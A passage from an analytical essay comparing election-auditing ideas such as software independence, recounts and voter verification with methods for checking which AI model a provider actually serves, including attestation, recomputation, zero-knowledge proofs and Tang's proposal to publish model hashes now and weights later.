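Remote attestation looks like a step backwards because it checks the machine, and software independence was meant to make that check unnecessary. Attestation is much better than the hash checks on voting machines, since the chip measures the software before it starts. But NEAR AI's intruder got in through a flaw in software that would have passed the check. Proofs and recomputation are closer to Rivest's idea because they check the computation. Whatever serving software the provider runs, an answer that does not follow from the committed weights should still fail the check.

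| AI method | Closest election method | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Sending test questions | Parallel testing, in which officials cast known votes on a few machines | Behaviour during the test |
| Remote attestation | Comparing the hash of a machine's software | The machine |
| Recomputing recorded answers | Repeating the count with an independent program | The computation |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Proof that the guardians decrypted the totals correctly | The computation |
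| No general equivalent | Counting paper ballots by hand | The result, against evidence the software did not create |

The analogy fails in the last row. The right result of an election depends on the votes, which exist whether or not anyone uses a computer. In a check of model identity, the "right" answer is whatever the audited model would have produced, and that model is itself software. Proofs and recomputation can remove the need to trust the software that serves the model, but users still have to trust the model itself.

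Users can sometimes check a model's answer against outside evidence. A pharmacist can compare the dose in an answer with the official leaflet, just as the West Virginia researchers measured exhaust on the road instead of inspecting Volkswagen's software. This is probably the closest AI equivalent of a paper ballot. It works only for questions that someone can answer without the model, and it tests whether the answer is correct, not which model wrote it.

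Randomness makes software independence hard to define for AI. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal condition. In its basic form, it requires that if someone alters the software, either every result the altered software gives is one the correct software could have given for the same votes, or an audit can detect the problem. An election has only one correct result, except in cases such as ties. But a language model that draws tokens at random has some tiny chance of producing almost any text, so the first half of the condition, applied literally to AI, would excuse almost any substitution.

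A useful version for AI would have to compare probabilities, as the statistical tests do, or fix the random seed, as Token-DiFR does. Kroll (2018) would favour fixing the seed, arguing in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that engineers can make any system reproducible, including one that uses randomness, and that failing to do so when it matters is malpractice. That seems a little harsh on AI providers, since small rounding differences between chips can change an answer even with a fixed seed. But deterministic software for running models exists, so providers have more choice than they might admit.

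Jamroga and colleagues also noticed that the original definition allows a system that rejects every result, because it sets no penalty for false alarms. AI tests can fail the same way, since a strict enough threshold will catch every substitution but also flag every honest provider.

### Secret votes and secret weights

*Moving to Evidence-Based Elections* describes the challenge of secure voting as giving the public evidence that the outcome is correct while revealing nothing about individual votes beyond the tally. An AI provider that uses zero-knowledge proofs wants to give evidence about an answer while revealing nothing about the weights. This sounds similar, but the secrecy protects the provider instead of voters.

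Voters are not allowed to give up ballot secrecy, because if they could prove how they had voted, they could sell their votes or an employer could demand the proof. Election designers therefore have to limit the evidence they give voters, even though voters are the people who need convincing. An AI provider has no such reason to limit evidence. It can give customers a signed copy of the question, the answer and the model's hash, which they can show to anyone.

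Keeping the weights secret protects the provider, which is the party under suspicion. The provider can waive this secrecy by publishing the weights or letting an auditor rerun them. Customers, however, may have no privacy from the provider. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving answers layer by layer, hides the weights from whoever checks the proof and can also hide the customer's input from them, but the provider still reads the full prompt. In an election, the equivalent would be letting officials read every vote while keeping their counting method secret.

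### Whether people check

A check works only if someone performs it, and voters are not very good at checking. The best-known evidence concerns ballot-marking devices, touchscreen machines that print a paper ballot for the voter to review. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard et al., 2020) describes an experiment with 241 participants in a realistic polling place, using real machines modified to put an error on every printed ballot. Among participants who got no special prompting, 40% looked over their ballot and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Both rates rose when poll workers told people to check, or when people had a written list of their choices to compare with.

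Cryptographic systems require voters to do more than read a printout. Dzieduszycka-Suinat and colleagues concluded from an initial usability study that making such systems usable for internet voting would take significant effort. They complain that nearly all the designs prioritize security over usability. In Fulton, Wisconsin, the challenge rate was only about 1%, even though the system was new and people had some reason to be curious about it.

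The usual reply is that a few people checking can protect everyone, and the arithmetic supports this. If a machine alters 100 ballots and each affected voter has a 6.6% chance of complaining, officials should expect about seven complaints, and the chance of getting none is about 0.1%.

When voters complain that their ballots are wrong, officials cannot tell whether the machine was hacked or the voters pressed the wrong name. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) therefore argue in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that voting systems should have two further properties. A system is contestable if it always produces public evidence of a problem when software causes a wrong outcome. It is defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence that a correct outcome is correct, so that they can rebut false claims of malfunction.

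With most AI services today, users cannot prove that a model was substituted, and providers cannot prove that it wasn't. During the Claude faults of 2025, for example, users could show that they had received bad answers but not what caused them. Honest providers would also benefit from a way to verify the model, because they could disprove false accusations of substitution.

Jamroga and colleagues add that voters' checks count as public evidence only if people know how many voters checked, how carefully they did it, and how any errors would come to light. For an AI service, the few-checkers argument also holds only if the provider makes the same commitment to everybody and cannot recognise the checkers. Even then, checkers can miss targeted changes. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 to affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, checkers would need more than 15,000 random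 checks for a 99% chance of including one affected request. Checkers who made up their own questions might never have found one, unless they happened to ask about building rival AI models.

Verification is easier to automate for AI than for voting. Only the voter knows what the ballot should say, so the voter has to check it. An AI user's app can compare the server's hash with a published list every time, and the user doesn't need to understand or remember anything. If the comparison fails, the app protects only that user unless it also reports the failure. People still have to examine the listed software, and four volunteer reviews missed the weakness in Venice's encryption.

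### Publishing the hash now and the weights later

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, proposes a scheme that would give AI something closer to a stored ballot. Audrey Tang, who was involved in setting up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, wrote the proposal in August 2026 after helping SpaceXAI publish the code of its "For You" recommendation engine. The complaint behind it is that "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow may be different models, and that no outsider can confirm that the system in a safety report is the one people use. Tang suggests three steps:

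1. Each version of a model carries a hash as part of its name, and the provider runs the model deterministically so that others can replay its answers.
2. The provider runs the tests for its safety report inside a trusted execution environment, which records the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. The provider places an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow and commits to a schedule for releasing it. The release might come, for example, once public models already surpass it on every risk that people track. Anyone could then verify the hash and the transcripts.

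Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

Until the third step, the release, users cannot check the hash in the model's name, and the provider could print it under answers from a different model. Afterwards, anyone who kept an old answer, along with the full prompt and settings, could rerun the prompt and see whether the hash was correct. This is in effect a delayed Benaloh challenge of the whole model, because the provider would not know which customers had kept their answers.

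The delay is also the main weakness. Release could take years if it depends on other models catching up, and the provider has a strong incentive to argue that they have not caught up yet. The proposal does not specify who would hold the copy or decide when the condition has been met. Some systems may never be suitable for release. Tang says releasing the running weights of the recommendation engine could lead to fraud. An exact copy of a deployed system might also include its filters, which attackers would want to study. Replaying answers also requires the same deterministic software and matching chips as recomputation.

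Tang's model for all this is the proprietary operating system, which now normally has reproducible builds, according to Tang. That is too generous to Apple, at least, because Dittmar and colleagues found no reproducible builds for Private Cloud Compute.

### Recounts, courts and rights

Finding an error matters more when somebody has the power to correct it. In an election with good paper ballots, officials or a court can order a recount, and a full hand count can replace the announced result. Losing candidates have a strong motive to ask for a recount. Rivest includes them among the people an audit is meant for, because it can convince them that they "lost fair and square". A 2024 judgment in India lets candidates request a check of the memory in 5% of the voting machines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* supports this approach because, in a close race, the candidate with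 the most to lose will pay for the check.

Neither customers nor rejected job applicants watch an AI provider as closely as a losing candidate watches the count. A customer who received a cheaper model has usually lost very little and may not know it. Rejected applicants may have lost a lot, but they rarely have the evidence or the money to pursue the matter.

In *The Right to Vote Securely*, Park finds it unclear whether current US law requires anyone to fix even the most egregious flaws in voting equipment, or whether voters have any recourse if nobody does. Federal guidelines adopted in February 2021 include software independence, but they are voluntary.

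AI law has focused more on how companies build models than on which model they serve. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it then places extra duties on the developer. Ansari compared this with a similar American threshold, since revoked, and an emerging British one. All three concern training and impose no obligations on how the model is run afterwards, so a company could meet its duties under them without ever showing a user which model had answered.

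People have some rights over automated decisions. Kroll mentions the EU's data protection law, which lets people see and correct the data a company holds on them, and US credit laws that require lenders to notify people of adverse decisions. These rights could help a rejected borrower discover a wrong income figure, but not whether the lender had used the model that passed its audit. Kroll also warns that good records are not enough for accountability, because the authorities may fail to act on them.

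Kroll and colleagues suggest a stronger rule, under which the law could require organisations either to use software that can prove how it reached a decision or to disclose their code and data, at least to a court. Judges who cannot evaluate the evidence could appoint a technical expert. For AI services, the rule would let providers choose between proving which model they used and opening their systems to inspection. Such proof may not be practical everywhere yet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* predicts that the cost of running both audits and services in protected hardware will limit verifiable audits to a few critical systems, and it leaves open how to enforce the use of particular safety filters.

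The remedy would also depend on what the model was for. If a funding agency used the wrong model, a court could order it to rescore the rejected proposals with the approved one, provided the agency had kept that model, the scoring rules and the proposals. Running the question through the right model would come too late for the pharmacy's customer, who took the dose months ago.
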